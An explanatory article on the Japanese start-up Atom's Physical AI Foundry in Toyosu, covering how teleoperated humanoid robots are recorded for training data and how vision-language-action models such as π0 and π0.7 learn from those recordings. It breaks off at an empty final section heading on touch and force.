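# Atom's Physical AI Foundry in Toyosu: collecting data to train humanoid robots

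## The opening in Toyosu and the company behind it

The Atom Physical AI Foundry is a centre in Tokyo that collects data for training humanoid robots. The Japanese start-up Atom opened it on 26 August 2026 in Toyosu, a waterfront district in Koto ward, where the company also has its offices. "Physical AI" means AI that perceives the physical world and acts in it through a machine such as a robot. "Foundry" usually means a plant that casts metal or, in electronics, one that makes chips to other firms' designs, but here it refers to a site that produces training data.

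The Japanese trade site Cloud Watch (2026) reported the opening two days later in *Atom Opens "Physical AI Foundry" Data-Collection Base in Toyosu*. Its headline linked the site to Atom's larger aim of making Japanese-built humanoids a core national industry. Cloud Watch described the Foundry as a data-collection centre, while Atom (2026), in a statement of 24 November, called it a development base that "produces" training data. The verb fits because very little of the data Atom wants exists until somebody makes a robot move.

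Atom (2026) described its plans for the site on 9 September, when it announced that it had won a place in GENIAC. Japan's economy ministry and the New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization (NEDO), a public funder of research, support AI development through this programme. At the Foundry, Atom will run its own humanoids through the kinds of tasks an industrial site would require, repeating each one under the same conditions so that the recordings form a usable dataset. It will then train models on that dataset, load them onto its robots, see where they fail, and change what it collects accordingly. Shunsuke Aoki, Atom's president, said in the same statement that competition in the field centres on how fast a company can complete this cycle.

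All of this was a plan in September. Since then, the site has opened and the GENIAC award has been made. Atom did not give the site's floor area, the number of robots or operators working there, or the first tasks they were to record in either its September or its November statement. It did say that the robots would be its own. That model was still in development two months after the opening, according to a photo caption in *Amazing Ventures 2: Atom*, an October profile by the business reporter Yokoyama (2026). So Atom is designing the robot while preparing to collect data with it, and a change to the hands or the sensors could make earlier recordings less useful.

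The project summary in NEDO's *Research and Development of a Japanese-Made Two-Armed, Two-Legged Humanoid and VLA Model* describes the intended work in more detail. Atom's robots are to pick and sort goods, supply parts to production lines and fit parts together, starting in logistics and later moving to the precise contact work of manufacturing. Atom wants the finished robot to do these jobs by itself, but the list does not show what its operators recorded first in Toyosu. In the summary, Atom also commits to opening part of its data-collection site to outsiders.

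Atom's opening in Toyosu is easily confused with that of a separate centre, which began full-scale operation on the same day. The drug maker Tsumura and four partners run that centre jointly, according to News On Japan's *Five Japanese Companies Launch Physical AI Data Collection Center*. The report has a Tokyo dateline, but Jiji Press's *Japanese Firms Launch AI School for Humanoid Robots* places the centre in Narashino, in neighbouring Chiba Prefecture. Jiji names two of the five companies, Tsumura and the machinery trader Yamazen, but not Atom.

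### A nine-month-old company

Aoki founded Atom in November 2025, nine months before it opened the Foundry. He named it after *Tetsuwan Atom*, Osamu Tezuka's manga about a robot boy, known in English as *Astro Boy*. The series ran from 1952 to 1968, during Japan's post-war growth, and the television version drew audience shares above 40 per cent at its peak, as Yokoyama (2026) recalled in an August article, *¥3 Billion Raised Within Half a Year of Founding*. The name is well loved in Japan, which suits a company that wants to win the country over to Japanese humanoids.

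Aoki came to humanoids from self-driving cars. He took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, a leading centre of research on autonomous driving, and worked there on joint projects with carmakers. He then co-founded the Japanese self-driving company Turing and served as its chief technology officer. He told Yokoyama that after one big home run with Turing, he felt he ought to aim for a bigger one. His background is relevant to the Foundry because self-driving systems, like humanoids, have to turn camera images into physical movement, and developers of both learn from recordings of people at the controls. The comparison is limited, since a car has only a few controls and mostly has to avoid touching things, while a humanoid has dozens of joints and has to handle objects.

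Yokoyama listed Atom's staff in October as "15 / 29". Either figure is small for a company that is designing a two-legged robot, training the model that controls it and running a site that supplies the data. Atom has had money to hire, having raised about ¥3 billion from investors by May 2026.

The clearest English account of whom the robots are for comes from one of those investors, the venture-capital firm Beyond Next Ventures. Its *Announcement of Our Investment in ATOM* (2026) names manufacturing and logistics as the main markets and gives three examples of the work: transport, replenishment and kitting. Replenishment means refilling shelves or line-side racks as stock runs down. Kitting means gathering the parts for one job into one tray or box, so that the worker who assembles them doesn't have to look for them. These tasks don't take great strength or speed, but they are awkward to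 automate because the parts, the boxes and the places they go keep changing.

Beyond Next Ventures argues for humanoids on the grounds that conventional industrial robots, though precise at predefined tasks, fit badly into production lines whose processes change often and into warehouses laid out for human workers. A machine with a human's shape could in principle use the same aisles, shelves and handles without a rebuild. The firm co-led Atom's first large funding round, so it stands to profit if others come to agree. Its argument is stronger for arms and hands than for legs, because warehouse floors are mostly flat and a robot with two arms on a wheeled base could reach many of the same shelves without having to balance. Atom has still chosen legs, which affects the Foundry's work because a two-legged robot must keep its footing while it lifts and reaches.

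Atom's stated goal is to raise Japan's gross domestic product by one per cent.

### What the robot has to learn

Atom's humanoid has two legs, two arms, five-fingered hands and sensors that measure force. To be useful in a warehouse, it needs a policy, the function that turns what a robot senses into its next movements. The policy is a function π such that *a* = π(*o*), where *o* is the robot's observations at a given moment (camera images, the angle of every joint, the forces on the hands) and *a* is the action that follows, such as a set of new target positions for the joints. The robot computes a new action from new observations many times a second, moving a little each time.

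Engineers program a conventional factory robot's movements by hand. This works when the part always arrives in the same place at the same angle. It fails when a box may be anywhere on a shelf, slightly crushed, with another box leaning on it, because nobody can write a rule for every case. The alternative is to learn the policy from examples.

Atom is developing a vision-language-action model (VLA), a policy that takes camera images and a spoken or written instruction and outputs robot movements. In the notation above, the instruction *l* becomes a second input, so *a* = π(*o*, *l*). A single model can then handle both "put the blue tray on the cart" and "refill the top shelf", where older methods would need a program for each. Atom intends to add touch and force to the usual inputs, according to NEDO's published summary. That makes sense for assembly work, where the hand often hides the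 part from the camera and the robot has to feel whether a peg has gone into its hole. Atom is also working on a world model, which predicts how the surroundings and the robot's own state will change.

The examples are to come from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot in real time while a computer records the robot's sensors and movements. The operator supplies the judgement that the robot lacks. If the operator guides the robot's hand round a crushed box and lifts the box, the recording shows what the robot sensed at each instant (*o*) and what it did next (*a*). A learning algorithm needs these matched pairs to estimate π.

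### Why the data are scarce

Developers of large language models could start without building a site like this because people had already put an enormous amount of text on the web for their own reasons, and developers could copy it. Text also contains what a model needs to learn to predict the next word, since the same page has both the preceding words and the word that follows. Researchers at Toyota note in *Advancing the Integration of Robots and AI to Drive Technological Innovation* that language models can draw easily on the internet, while robot data on a comparable scale are hard to collect.

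No such by-product exists for robots. The web holds a vast amount of video of people packing boxes, but the video does not record joint angles or grip force, and it shows human hands, which differ from the robot's. Developers can make some use of such footage, but it lacks the action *a* in a form that a robot could execute.

Japan's factories have relied on industrial robots for decades. The AI Robot Association (AIRoA), a Japanese industry body, credits the country with strong technology in industrial robots but finds it short of the data that AI robots require, in a plan on the economy ministry's website, METI's *Study on Building a Robot-Motion Dataset for Training*. Factory robots don't necessarily supply that data, because many repeat the same motions. A welding arm that follows one programmed path for a year produces a year of nearly identical recordings, and a model could learn little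 from them about handling a box in an unexpected place.

AIRoA's own remedy was to propose recording 100,000 hours of robot movement on at least 35 standard machines, and it described the result as the largest dataset of its kind in the world. With 35 robots, each would have to record for about 2,860 hours, or some 357 eight-hour days, even if every hour yielded a usable recording. Web pages can be copied with almost no effort, but each new hour of teleoperation takes an hour of both a robot's and an operator's time.

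Robot makers can respond to the shortage by sharing data or the work of collecting it. AIRoA planned to release its dataset for others to use, and the companies in Narashino pooled their resources because collection on this scale is difficult for a single firm, Jiji Press reported. Atom chose early on to collect its own data. In May, the South Korean outlet Digital Today, citing Japan's ITmedia, reported that Atom planned data-collection centres to secure training data directly.

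There are sound reasons for that choice. Another company's robot has different joints and often a simple gripper instead of five fingers, so Atom would have to adapt its recordings. A company that owns the site can also quickly record more of whatever its robot got wrong, which is the loop that Aoki described. In September, Atom pointed to a need, also recognised in Japanese policy, for home-grown models that can use the country's industrial data while protecting them. Manufacturers may well hesitate to let recordings of their production lines leave the country, and Atom is counting on this. According to NEDO's published summary, the company plans to start selling robots and related services in fiscal 2030, with data that stay in Japan as one of the selling points.

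The price of independence is that Atom must fill the dataset largely by its own efforts, one recorded attempt at a time.

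## How a robot's work is recorded

To record a robot taking a metal bracket from a shelf and laying it in a tray, the basic movement of kitting, an operator guides the robot through the job while a computer records it. One recorded attempt, from start to finish, is called an episode. Episodes are short. Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 310,000 of them for *RoboMIND 2.0*, using six kinds of two-armed robot. The recordings total just over 1,000 hours, or roughly 12 seconds per episode.

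According to NEDO's summary of Atom's plan, operators will teleoperate real robots and record data that include vision, force and the state of the joints. The summary does not specify which controls the operators will use, how many cameras the robot will carry or who will check the results. The best guide to those details is general practice elsewhere. The order of the work varies little. Boston Dynamics, the American company that makes the humanoid Atlas, for example, teleoperates both the real robot and a simulated one, processes and labels the recordings, trains a policy on them, tests it and starts again.

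### Setting the scene

Before the first attempt, staff set out the shelf, the bracket and the tray, write the task instruction, and bring the robot to a fixed home pose. They also calibrate the robot. Each joint has a sensor that reports its angle relative to a zero mark, and if the zero marks on two robots differ by two degrees, the same reading means a different arm position on each. *IMBench* (2026), a manipulation benchmark, repeated calibration at the start of every session.

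The shelf's height and distance also matter, because an arm that can reach a point cannot always do so with the hand at the right angle. The Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, which has records of more than 200,000 hours of collection, modelled 25 two-armed robots in *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), a study on the website of the Chinese robot maker AgiBot. With each design at its best table height, humanoid arms could manage on average 52 per cent of the downward-pointing hand directions tested above a table, against 80 per cent for arms mounted on the table. Letting the shoulder shift by up to 15 centimetres, as it does when a robot bends or turns at the waist, made the reachable area 3.4 to 5.5 times as large. A humanoid's operator therefore has to control the waist as well as both arms. The calculation left out balance, which a legged robot like Atom's has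 to keep while it bends.

Atom intends to repeat each task under matched conditions. The cameras, calibration and instructions should stay the same so that recordings from different days are consistent, but between attempts somebody should move the bracket, turn it over, swap the tray or put a box in the way. If the bracket always lies in the same corner of the same shelf, the recordings will be nearly as alike as a welding arm's, and a model can reproduce the movement without using the camera.

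### From the operator's arm to the robot's

The controls differ a good deal from robot to robot, even within one project. For arms on a workbench, Hou and colleagues used a light, low-cost device whose joints match the robot's, so when the operator bends the device's elbow, the robot's elbow bends too. Operators of another model wore a virtual-reality headset, and those of the humanoid Tien Kung wore motion-capture suits. For a wheeled robot called Tian Yi, one person controlled the arms and another pushed the base by hand so that the computer could record how it should drive.

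A matching arm needs almost no translation between person and machine. A headset or a suit needs more, because human and robot arms differ in length and bend in different places. The software usually starts from the position of the hand. Under absolute mapping, it computes the robot's target hand position *x*ᵣ from the operator's hand position *x*ₕ as

*x*ᵣ = *k* · *x*ₕ + *b*

where *k* scales the movement and *b* lines up the two workspaces. The same human pose always gives the same robot pose, which is easy to learn, but the operator's own reach limits the robot's. Relative mapping uses only the change in position, Δ*x*ᵣ = *k* · Δ*x*ₕ. The operator can then press a button to disconnect, bring the hand back to a comfortable place and carry on, much as people lift a computer mouse at the edge of a desk. Each press leaves a pause in the recording. The Maniformer team recommends absolute mapping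 for large, continuous movements and relative mapping for work in a small area or for operators who often have to change posture.

The computer then uses inverse kinematics to calculate joint angles that put the hand at its target, *x*ᵣ. If *f*(*q*) gives the hand's position and orientation for joint angles *q*, the software searches for a *q* that satisfies *f*(*q*) = *x*ᵣ and stays within every joint's limits. An arm with seven joints usually has many solutions, so the software picks one close to the current pose to stop the elbow from swinging about.

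Reaching for the bracket may also take a step, a bend and a turn of the head. An operator who does all of this with one pair of hand controllers must switch between body parts and move them one at a time. The Maniformer team timed operators as they had a robot pick an item off the floor and put it on a table behind the robot, 30 times with each of three control setups. The median time was 35.7 seconds with everything on the hand controllers, 26.7 seconds when software moved the waist, and 16.7 seconds when the operator's headset also steered the base and the head. Switching from the slowest setup to the fastest could by itself double the number of episodes a site records for each operator hour it pays for.

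Operators also need to see the result of a movement in time to correct it. The Maniformer team breaks the delay down as

*T* = *T*(command) + *T*(processing) + max *T*(body part) + *T*(video)

The third term is the response time of the slowest body part that the task needs, so a fast arm helps little if the hand is slow. In a simulated reaching task with a two-centimetre target, an extra 200 milliseconds of delay doubled the mean completion time from about 13 seconds to 26, and 800 milliseconds raised it to about 62. Below about 100 milliseconds, reducing the delay further made little difference. When the delay is long, the operator overshoots, waits to see the result and moves back, and the recording includes all of this.

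Quoted delays can mislead, however. *Humanoid Everyday* (2025), which presents a dataset of humanoid manipulation, reports that splitting control, sensing and recording into separate processes halved collection time compared with the robot maker's own software and cut control delay from 500 milliseconds to 2. The halved collection time is the more useful result, because the 2 milliseconds can cover only part of the loop. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second needs 33 milliseconds to produce the next one. The Maniformer team found that some filters ran in less than a hundredth of a millisecond but still made some movements lag by more than 200 milliseconds.

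### Why the streams must share a clock

An episode is a series of matched measurements. Narayanan, Shahapurkar and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation*, a study from the German engineering group Siemens, write it as

τ = {(*I*ₜ, *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)}, *t* = 1, …, *T*

where *I*ₜ is the camera image at time step *t*, *s*ₜ is the robot's own state, such as its joint angles, and *a*ₜ is the operator's command. The image and the state together make up the observation *o*.

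The formula assumes that the image, state and command in each step belong to the same instant. Aligning them takes some engineering. A camera may produce 30 images a second while the joint sensors produce 100 readings, and each image reaches the computer late because the camera first has to expose and send it. If the computer timestamps each item on arrival, or if the camera and the arm run on clocks that drift apart, the recording pairs images with joint angles from another moment.

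If a hand approaches the bracket at 20 centimetres a second and the images lag by three frames, or 100 milliseconds, the image paired with the moment the operator closes the fingers shows the hand still two centimetres short of the bracket. A model trained on many such episodes learns to close the hand too early. The usual remedy is to timestamp every image and joint reading from a common clock at the moment of capture, then pair each image with the nearest joint reading. At 100 joint readings a second, the nearest is never more than 5 milliseconds away, and the hand moves one millimetre in that time.

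Dropped frames cause the same trouble if the software counts images instead of timing them. When the computer falls behind and loses four images, it pairs every later image with a command from the wrong moment. A delay in the picture on the operator's screen makes the operator clumsy, but if the time stamps are correct, the recording still shows the clumsy movement accurately. Wrong time stamps spoil even a perfect demonstration, and an inspector who only watches the video will probably miss the error.

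According to NEDO's summaries, Highlanders, another company in the GENIAC programme, will synchronise its camera, joint, torque and touch data. Atom's entry doesn't mention synchronisation, though a model that combines vision with force could hardly learn without it.

### What force, touch and fingers add

When the hand blocks the camera's view, the video cannot show whether the fingers are touching the bracket or how hard they are pressing. A force sensor in the wrist or a joint measures the load there, so its reading rises as the bracket's weight passes from the shelf to the hand, and jumps if the bracket catches on the shelf's edge. Touch sensors in the fingertips detect where the fingers touch the bracket and whether it has started to slip. Hou and colleagues recorded touch data in 12,000 of their episodes and found that adding it to a model's inputs improved fine manipulation. Atom wants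 its model to use touch data too, so its operators will presumably have to record it.

Force also matters during recording. Under stiff position control, a robot tries to follow the operator's command exactly, even when a hinge or a table top is in the way. Under compliant control, it gives a little when it meets resistance. The Maniformer team had experienced operators try both, 30 times per task. The operators succeeded every time at stacking blocks with either type of control. With stiff control, they succeeded in 83 per cent of attempts at opening a door, 80 per cent at wiping a whiteboard and 87 per cent at carrying a box with two hands. With compliant control, they succeeded every time at these tasks too. In representative recordings of the door task, the peak force was 120 newtons with stiff control and 35 with compliant control.

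In the team's archive, 18.5 per cent of the collection hours went on tasks that clearly need compliance, and another 38.7 per cent on tasks that would benefit from it, such as folding or tight fits. Much of Atom's early logistics work, such as picking and sorting, probably resembles the block task. The assembly work it plans for later is closer to the door task, and Atom would lose episodes if it used a stiff robot there.

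Atom has also chosen a hand that is hard to control from a distance. A two-jaw gripper needs only one number, the distance between its jaws, and the operator can set that with a trigger. A five-fingered hand may have anywhere from six to twenty motors, and nobody can work twenty triggers. Operators normally wear a glove or hold a hand in front of a tracking camera, and software converts the pose of their fingers into one that the robot can take. Copying the joint angles doesn't work well, because the fingers differ in length and a pinch that closes on the operator's hand can leave a gap on the robot's. A common method is to match the fingertips, choosing the joint angles *q* that minimise

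Σᵢ ‖*p*ᵢ(*q*) − *k* · *h*ᵢ‖²

where *p*ᵢ(*q*) is the position of the robot's fingertip *i*, *h*ᵢ is the position of the operator's, and *k* allows for the difference in size. The match is never exact, and a few millimetres can decide whether the fingers hold a thin bracket or push it off the shelf. Tracking cameras also lose sight of fingers behind the palm. Unless the controls push back, the operator has to judge the grip by eye.

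Narayanan and colleagues had novices steer a small Chinese humanoid, the Unitree G1, through a headset that tracks the hands. They attributed beginners' poor episodes partly to the mental effort of coordinating so many joints, and partly to weak depth perception and awkward camera angles. The quality of an episode is also harder to measure when the robot has five-fingered hands. The Siemens software counts how often a gripper opens and closes, since frequent changes suggest an unsure grasp, but a five-fingered hand can close on an object in many ways and has no single open-or-shut state to count.

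### How much data an hour produces

Nearly all of the volume comes from the cameras. Assume three of them, the number that News On Japan reported on the robots at the separate centre in Narashino, where they sit on the head and arms. Assume also colour images of 640 by 480 pixels, three bytes per pixel and 30 images a second. The video then amounts to

640 × 480 × 3 bytes × 30 × 3 cameras ≈ 83 MB per second

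or about 300 GB an hour before compression. Now add sixty joint and force readings of four bytes each, taken 100 times a second:

60 × 4 bytes × 100 = 24 kB per second

That comes to less than 0.1 GB an hour. A 12-second episode would take up about 1 GB, almost all of it pictures.

Force and joint data take up so little space compared with video that a site has no reason to limit them. Taking the readings ten times as often would still produce less than 1 GB an hour, whereas a fourth camera would add another 100 GB an hour. Compression makes the video much smaller because successive images of a shelf hardly differ, but heavy compression blurs small details such as the edge of a thin bracket. The computer has to write all of this to disk as it arrives, and frames can be lost if it falls behind.

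Hou and colleagues store each episode in a single HDF5 file, a format that keeps many tables of numbers together. The file holds colour and depth images from several cameras, the state of the robot and its hands, and the operator's body movements. With one file per episode, staff can delete a bad attempt without touching the rest.

### Resetting, labelling and checking

Once the bracket is in the tray, the operator returns the robot to its home pose and pauses briefly before the recording stops. Someone then resets the scene by putting the bracket back on the shelf. Resets produce no data, so a figure for hourly output means little unless readers know whether the hours include reset time.

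*SuperSuit* (2026), a study of a control interface for mobile robots, is unusually exact about how it calculates its hourly rate. The rate is the number of valid episodes divided by the total time spent on demonstrations, resets, failed attempts, robot recovery and spoken commentary. It excludes about ten minutes of calibration for each hardware configuration, about three minutes of set-up when the operator or the workspace changes, and time spent later dividing and correcting the recordings. The only operator was an expert with about 1,000 hours of practice, so a site staffed by newcomers should expect a lower rate.

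An hour of work can yield much less than an hour of usable recordings. In a hypothetical case where each attempt takes 12 seconds and resetting takes another 18, an operator completes 120 episodes in an hour and records 24 minutes of movement. If inspectors then reject one episode in five, about 19 minutes remain.

The recordings also need written descriptions, because a VLA learns from instructions as well as images. Hou and colleagues split long tasks into stages wherever the robot switches from moving around to handling objects, and used Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro to describe each stage. For the bracket, the descriptions might be "go to the shelf" and "pick up the bracket and place it in the tray". This is much cheaper than paying people to label 310,000 episodes, but a language model can make the same mistake throughout a dataset, whereas different human labellers would make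 different mistakes.

At the end of each day, the team checked a random sample of the recordings and told the operators at once about any problems. Quality-control staff then reviewed the remaining videos against twelve criteria, noted the time and nature of each fault, and marked the episode for deletion, correction or a new attempt. A few criteria concerned equipment faults, such as frozen images or a shaking arm, but most concerned technique, such as a second try at a grasp, a bump against a neighbouring box, a needless detour or a movement that was too fast. The *IMBench* team used a simpler filter, in which a person rated each episode from 1 to 5 and discarded everything below 4 before any automatic checks.

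An episode can fail under either system even if the bracket reached the tray. Atom sets its data targets in effective hours, meaning hours usable for training, so a site that keeps every successful attempt will report more hours than a stricter one for the same work. Neither Atom's September statement nor NEDO's summary gives a discard rate or the criteria for an effective hour.

There is good evidence that strict standards for demonstrations help. The Maniformer team trained four models on a block-moving task, each with 100 demonstrations. The share of demonstrations that succeeded but contained pauses and detours ranged from zero to 80 per cent. The models smoothed out more than half of the added jerkiness but kept about 90 per cent of the extra distance, so the robot would repeat most of an operator's detour every time it did the job. It took 32.6 seconds when 80 per cent of the demonstrations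 were faulty, compared with 25.3 seconds when none were.

Some faults don't show up in the video. In another experiment, the Maniformer team shifted the joint readings in its training data to imitate robots with different zero marks, then had the trained robot pass a test tube from one hand to the other and insert it in a rack. The robot succeeded in the precise part of the task in 67 per cent of trials when a quarter of the training episodes had correct readings, and in 27 per cent when none did. These figures are rough, with only 30 trials per group, and the shifts were artificial, but the gap is too large to put down to chance. When the robot doing the task had a wrong zero mark itself, all 30 trials failed. A site therefore needs to record each robot's calibration alongside its episodes, particularly a site like Atom's, whose robot is still changing.

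### The operators

Where the operator stands also affects the data. Somebody beside the robot can see things that its cameras cannot, which makes the job easier, but the robot has more trouble learning from the recording. The Maniformer team put a block outside the robot's initial view, to be picked up with the nearer hand. When operators already knew where the block was and reached straight for it, the robot trained on their recordings chose the correct arm about half the time. When they first made the robot lean over and look, it chose correctly in all 30 trials. An operator who works only from the robot's own cameras has to search in this way, so the recording includes the search.

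Viewing the feed from those cameras in a headset is tiring, though. In the same team's tests, people lasted an average of 62 minutes at an ordinary screen before they reported discomfort, and 19 minutes in a headset. The team ran only nine sessions with each device and excluded two headset sessions, of 3 and 8 minutes, as outliers. Including them lowers the headset average to about 16 minutes. Hou and colleagues rotated shifts and kept the workplace quiet to reduce fatigue and wandering attention.

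Operators produce much more with practice. The Maniformer team tracked six operators working at ordinary screens, who began at about 180 to 400 successfully handled items per effective hour and reached 790 to 1,030 after five to seven weeks. These figures count items, not episodes of a long task. In *IMBench*, operators completed 50 to 60 practice runs on each task before their recordings counted. All ten were men aged 21 to 34 from a university, usually an easier group to train than the mixed workforce a commercial site would have to recruit.

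Training also has to teach operators to do a task the same way. If one person always carries the bracket round the left side of a box and another goes round the right, both do the job well, but a simple model that averages their movements will steer into the box. A site can avoid this by setting one route in a written protocol, or by deliberately recording both routes and using a model that can distinguish between them.

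Narayanan and colleagues tried to correct operators' technique immediately. Their software measures jerky motion, stalls, needless gripper movements and commands close to their limits, and compares them with thresholds taken from expert demonstrations. It then uses a language model to explain to the operator what went wrong, when, and what to change next time. In a pilot with three beginners, the one who received this advice straight after each episode improved faster than the other two. This is weak evidence, since that person may simply have been a quicker learner. Immediate advice is still attractive for a site that would otherwise discover a bad habit only after a day's recording.

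The Maniformer team recommends screens for long sessions at a fixed station, and headsets with body tracking for tasks that involve bending, walking and looking around. Atom's robot has legs so that it can do the second kind of task. If its operators need headsets and tire as quickly as the people in those tests, the Foundry will have to rotate several operators on each robot to keep it recording all day.

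## How recordings become a model that controls a robot

Once a site has checked and stored its episodes, engineers use them to train the policy that will control the robot. The usual method is imitation learning, in which the policy learns to reproduce the actions in recorded demonstrations. Each time step of each episode is one training example.

### Copying the operator

A policy can return a single action, but for training it helps if the policy gives every possible action a probability. Engineers can then measure how likely it was to do what the operator did. They use the loss

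*L*(θ) = −E[log π(*a* | *o*, *l*; θ)]

As before, *o* is the observation, *l* the instruction and *a* the operator's command. θ stands for the policy's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts a little at a time to reduce the loss. π(*a* | *o*, *l*; θ) is the probability that the policy gives to the operator's command, log is the natural logarithm, and E means the average over the time steps in the dataset.

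Three steps of the bracket job are reaching forward, closing the fingers and lifting. If a half-trained policy gives the operator's commands for these steps probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 0.22 and 2.30, and the loss is their average, 1.07. Most of the loss comes from the lift, where the operator's command had a very low probability, so training corrects that step the most. If the probabilities rise to 0.7, 0.9 and 0.6, the loss falls to 0.32.

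A simple policy handles continuous joint movements by outputting one best guess, μ, and treating the operator's command, *a*, as scattered around it in a bell curve. If the curve's spread is fixed, minimising the loss means minimising the squared error (*a* − μ)², which makes μ the average of the demonstrated commands. So if some operators went round a box on the left and others on the right, a simple model steers into it.

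### How small errors grow

A policy can have a low loss on the recordings and still fail on the robot. The operators' movements produced all the recorded images, but on the job the policy's own movements determine what the cameras show next. If the hand drifts a centimetre off the usual path, the images differ slightly from the recorded ones, the next action is slightly less reliable, and the drift grows. A second or two later the hand may be pressing against the side of the shelf, where the policy's output is little better than a guess because no recording contains that view.

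If the policy issues 50 commands a second for 12 seconds, it issues 600 in all. If each carries a probability *p* = 0.001 of slipping into unfamiliar states from which the policy never returns, the chance of finishing without a slip is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰⁰, or about 55 per cent. For small *p*, the expected number of off-course commands in a task of *T* steps is roughly *pT*²/2, so a task twice as long has about four times as many. If the policy could recover from nine slips in ten, the chance of an unrecoverable slip at each command would fall to 0.0001 and about 94 per cent of attempts would succeed. Real slips cluster at difficult moments such as the grasp, but recovery helps about as much there.

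To teach the policy to recover from errors, staff run the trained policy on the robot. When something goes wrong, an operator takes over, brings the hand back and finishes the job. Engineers add these corrective demonstrations to the dataset and retrain the policy. The new recordings start in states that the policy's errors produce, which a skilled operator working alone would rarely enter. Researchers call this procedure dataset aggregation, or DAgger, when it is repeated.

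Strict quality control can also remove useful data. In *π0* (2024), a paper from the American robotics company Physical Intelligence, Black, Brown and colleagues argue that a model trained only on high-quality data does not learn to recover from mistakes, because such data contain few of them, while a model trained only on mixed data learns to recover but works inefficiently. They therefore trained first on a broad mixture and then on a smaller, carefully chosen set. Hou and colleagues list a second try at a grasp as a fault, but deleting every episode that contains one also removes demonstrations of how to recover from a missed grasp.

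Physical Intelligence has since found a way to keep such episodes without copying their faults. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) trained a model on labelled episodes that included failures and clumsy attempts. People scored each episode's quality from 1 to 5 and marked the segments that contained a mistake, and the computer added the episode's length. The labels are part of the model's input, so at run time engineers can ask for a fast, high-quality attempt without mistakes. According to the paper, training without such labels would average good and bad strategies together. With this method, failed attempts at a site like the Foundry would be worth labelling and storing, if someone pays for the labelling.

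### Inside a vision-language-action model

A VLA usually starts as a vision-language model, which has learned from images and text to connect words with what pictures show. Engineers then train it further on robot recordings. Black and colleagues began with PaliGemma, an openly available model with 3 billion parameters. Because such a model can already recognize a tray, the robot recordings only need to show how to put something in one.

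The model π0 (pronounced "pi-zero") takes two or three camera images, an instruction and the robot's joint angles as input. Image encoders convert each image into a series of vectors, which are lists of numbers. The words of the instruction are also converted into vectors of the same length, and a linear layer does the same for the joint angles. Because all the inputs share one format, the network can relate the word "bracket" to the part of the image that shows one.

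The action expert, a smaller network of 300 million parameters, uses the result to compute the next 50 actions, called an action chunk. At π0's top rate of 50 actions a second, a chunk lasts one second. The robot often carries out only part of it before the cameras take new pictures and the model computes another chunk.

If the robot carries out 25 of the 50 actions each time, the model runs 24 times during a 12-second job instead of 600, and the movement within each chunk stays smooth. However, the robot reacts more slowly. If somebody moves the bracket just after a chunk has begun, up to half a second passes before the model receives a new image, and a hand moving at 20 centimetres a second travels 10 centimetres in that time. Executing fewer actions per chunk shortens the delay but means running the large model more often.

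### Turning noise into movement

Some earlier VLAs produced actions the way language models produce text. Google's RT-2, for example, expressed robot movements in a form compatible with word tokens, according to *From World Action Models to Embodied Brains* (2026). This method reuses the language model's machinery but is poorly suited to fast, fine movement. A chunk of 50 actions for a robot with 30 joints contains 1,500 numbers, and a model that writes one token per number would have to produce them one at a time.

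π0 instead uses flow matching, a variant of the diffusion methods behind many image generators. It starts with random numbers and shifts them all together, in a few steps, until they form a plausible movement. To train it, the computer takes a recorded chunk *A* and a random chunk ε and mixes them:

*x*(λ) = λ*A* + (1 − λ)ε

At λ = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at λ = 1 it is the operator's real movement. As λ increases, *x* travels in a straight line at velocity *A* − ε. The network *v* learns to estimate that velocity from the mixture and the observation, by minimising

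E‖*v*(*x*(λ), λ, *o*; θ) − (*A* − ε)‖²

where *o* includes the instruction. Black and colleagues print the difference with the opposite sign, but their own rule for generating actions needs *A* − ε in order to move from noise towards the action. That rule is

*x*(λ + 0.1) = *x*(λ) + 0.1 · *v*

and the computer applies it ten times. Consider a single number in the chunk, say a joint movement of 0.6 units, with a random starting value of −1.4. The velocity is 0.6 − (−1.4) = 2.0, so each step adds 0.2. After five steps the value is −0.4, and after ten it is 0.6. The images and the instruction don't change during the ten steps, so the computer processes them once and reruns only the action expert.

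Flow matching also deals with the two routes round the box. In a simple example, the left route is −1, the right route is +1, and operators used them equally often. If the mixture halfway through (λ = 0.5) is 0.3, Bayes' rule gives a 77 per cent chance that it came from a right-hand demonstration, so the estimated velocity points towards the right-hand route. At λ = 0.8, a value of 0.5 almost certainly came from a right-hand demonstration. The network still averages, but only over the demonstrations that could have produced the current mixture, and before long these all follow the same route. The random start therefore determines which way the robot goes round the box.

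### The models of 2026

π0.7, which Physical Intelligence introduced in April 2026, keeps this design and enlarges it to about 5 billion parameters, of which 860 million belong to the action expert. It also takes in a compressed history of recent images, so that it can use information about things that have left the camera's view. Its training objective is the imitation loss with the sign reversed, although flow matching only approximates it.

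The main change in π0.7 is in the instructions it can receive. Besides the overall task, these can include the next subtask in words and a picture of how the scene should look shortly afterwards. A picture of the gripper on the fridge handle shows how to hold it, which the words "open the fridge door" don't specify. A separate world model, built on an image generator, produces these pictures.

Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 could operate an espresso machine, fold laundry and fold boxes without extra training for each task. It also folded a T-shirt with a robot for which the training data included no laundry folding, and did as well as expert operators on their first attempts with that robot. A redesigned hand could make Atom's earlier recordings less valuable, but they would lose less value if skills transfer between robots. The evidence for this is weaker for a two-legged robot with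 five-fingered hands, because the robots that Black and colleagues list for the original π0 were single arms, pairs of arms and mobile manipulators.

People can also talk π0.7 through an unfamiliar job one step at a time, such as loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. The team then used the spoken instructions to train a higher-level policy that gives them automatically. A site could therefore need less teleoperation when a new task consists of familiar movements in a new order.

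Competitors have moved quickly too. In July, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2, which has whole-body control, and the chip maker NVIDIA released version 1.7 of its humanoid model GR00T, according to the references in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026). NVIDIA unveiled GR00T 2 on 1 December, according to the news tracker AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI*. The tracker also reported that the company Multiverse Computing had compressed the older π0.5 model by 60 per cent. The compressed version runs on a robot computer with 8 GB of memory, where the original ran out of memory, and scored 30.8 per cent on the MolmoSpaces benchmark, compared with 20.5 per cent for the original. A model small enough to run on a humanoid's own computer lets the robot keep working without a network connection.

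### Adding touch and force

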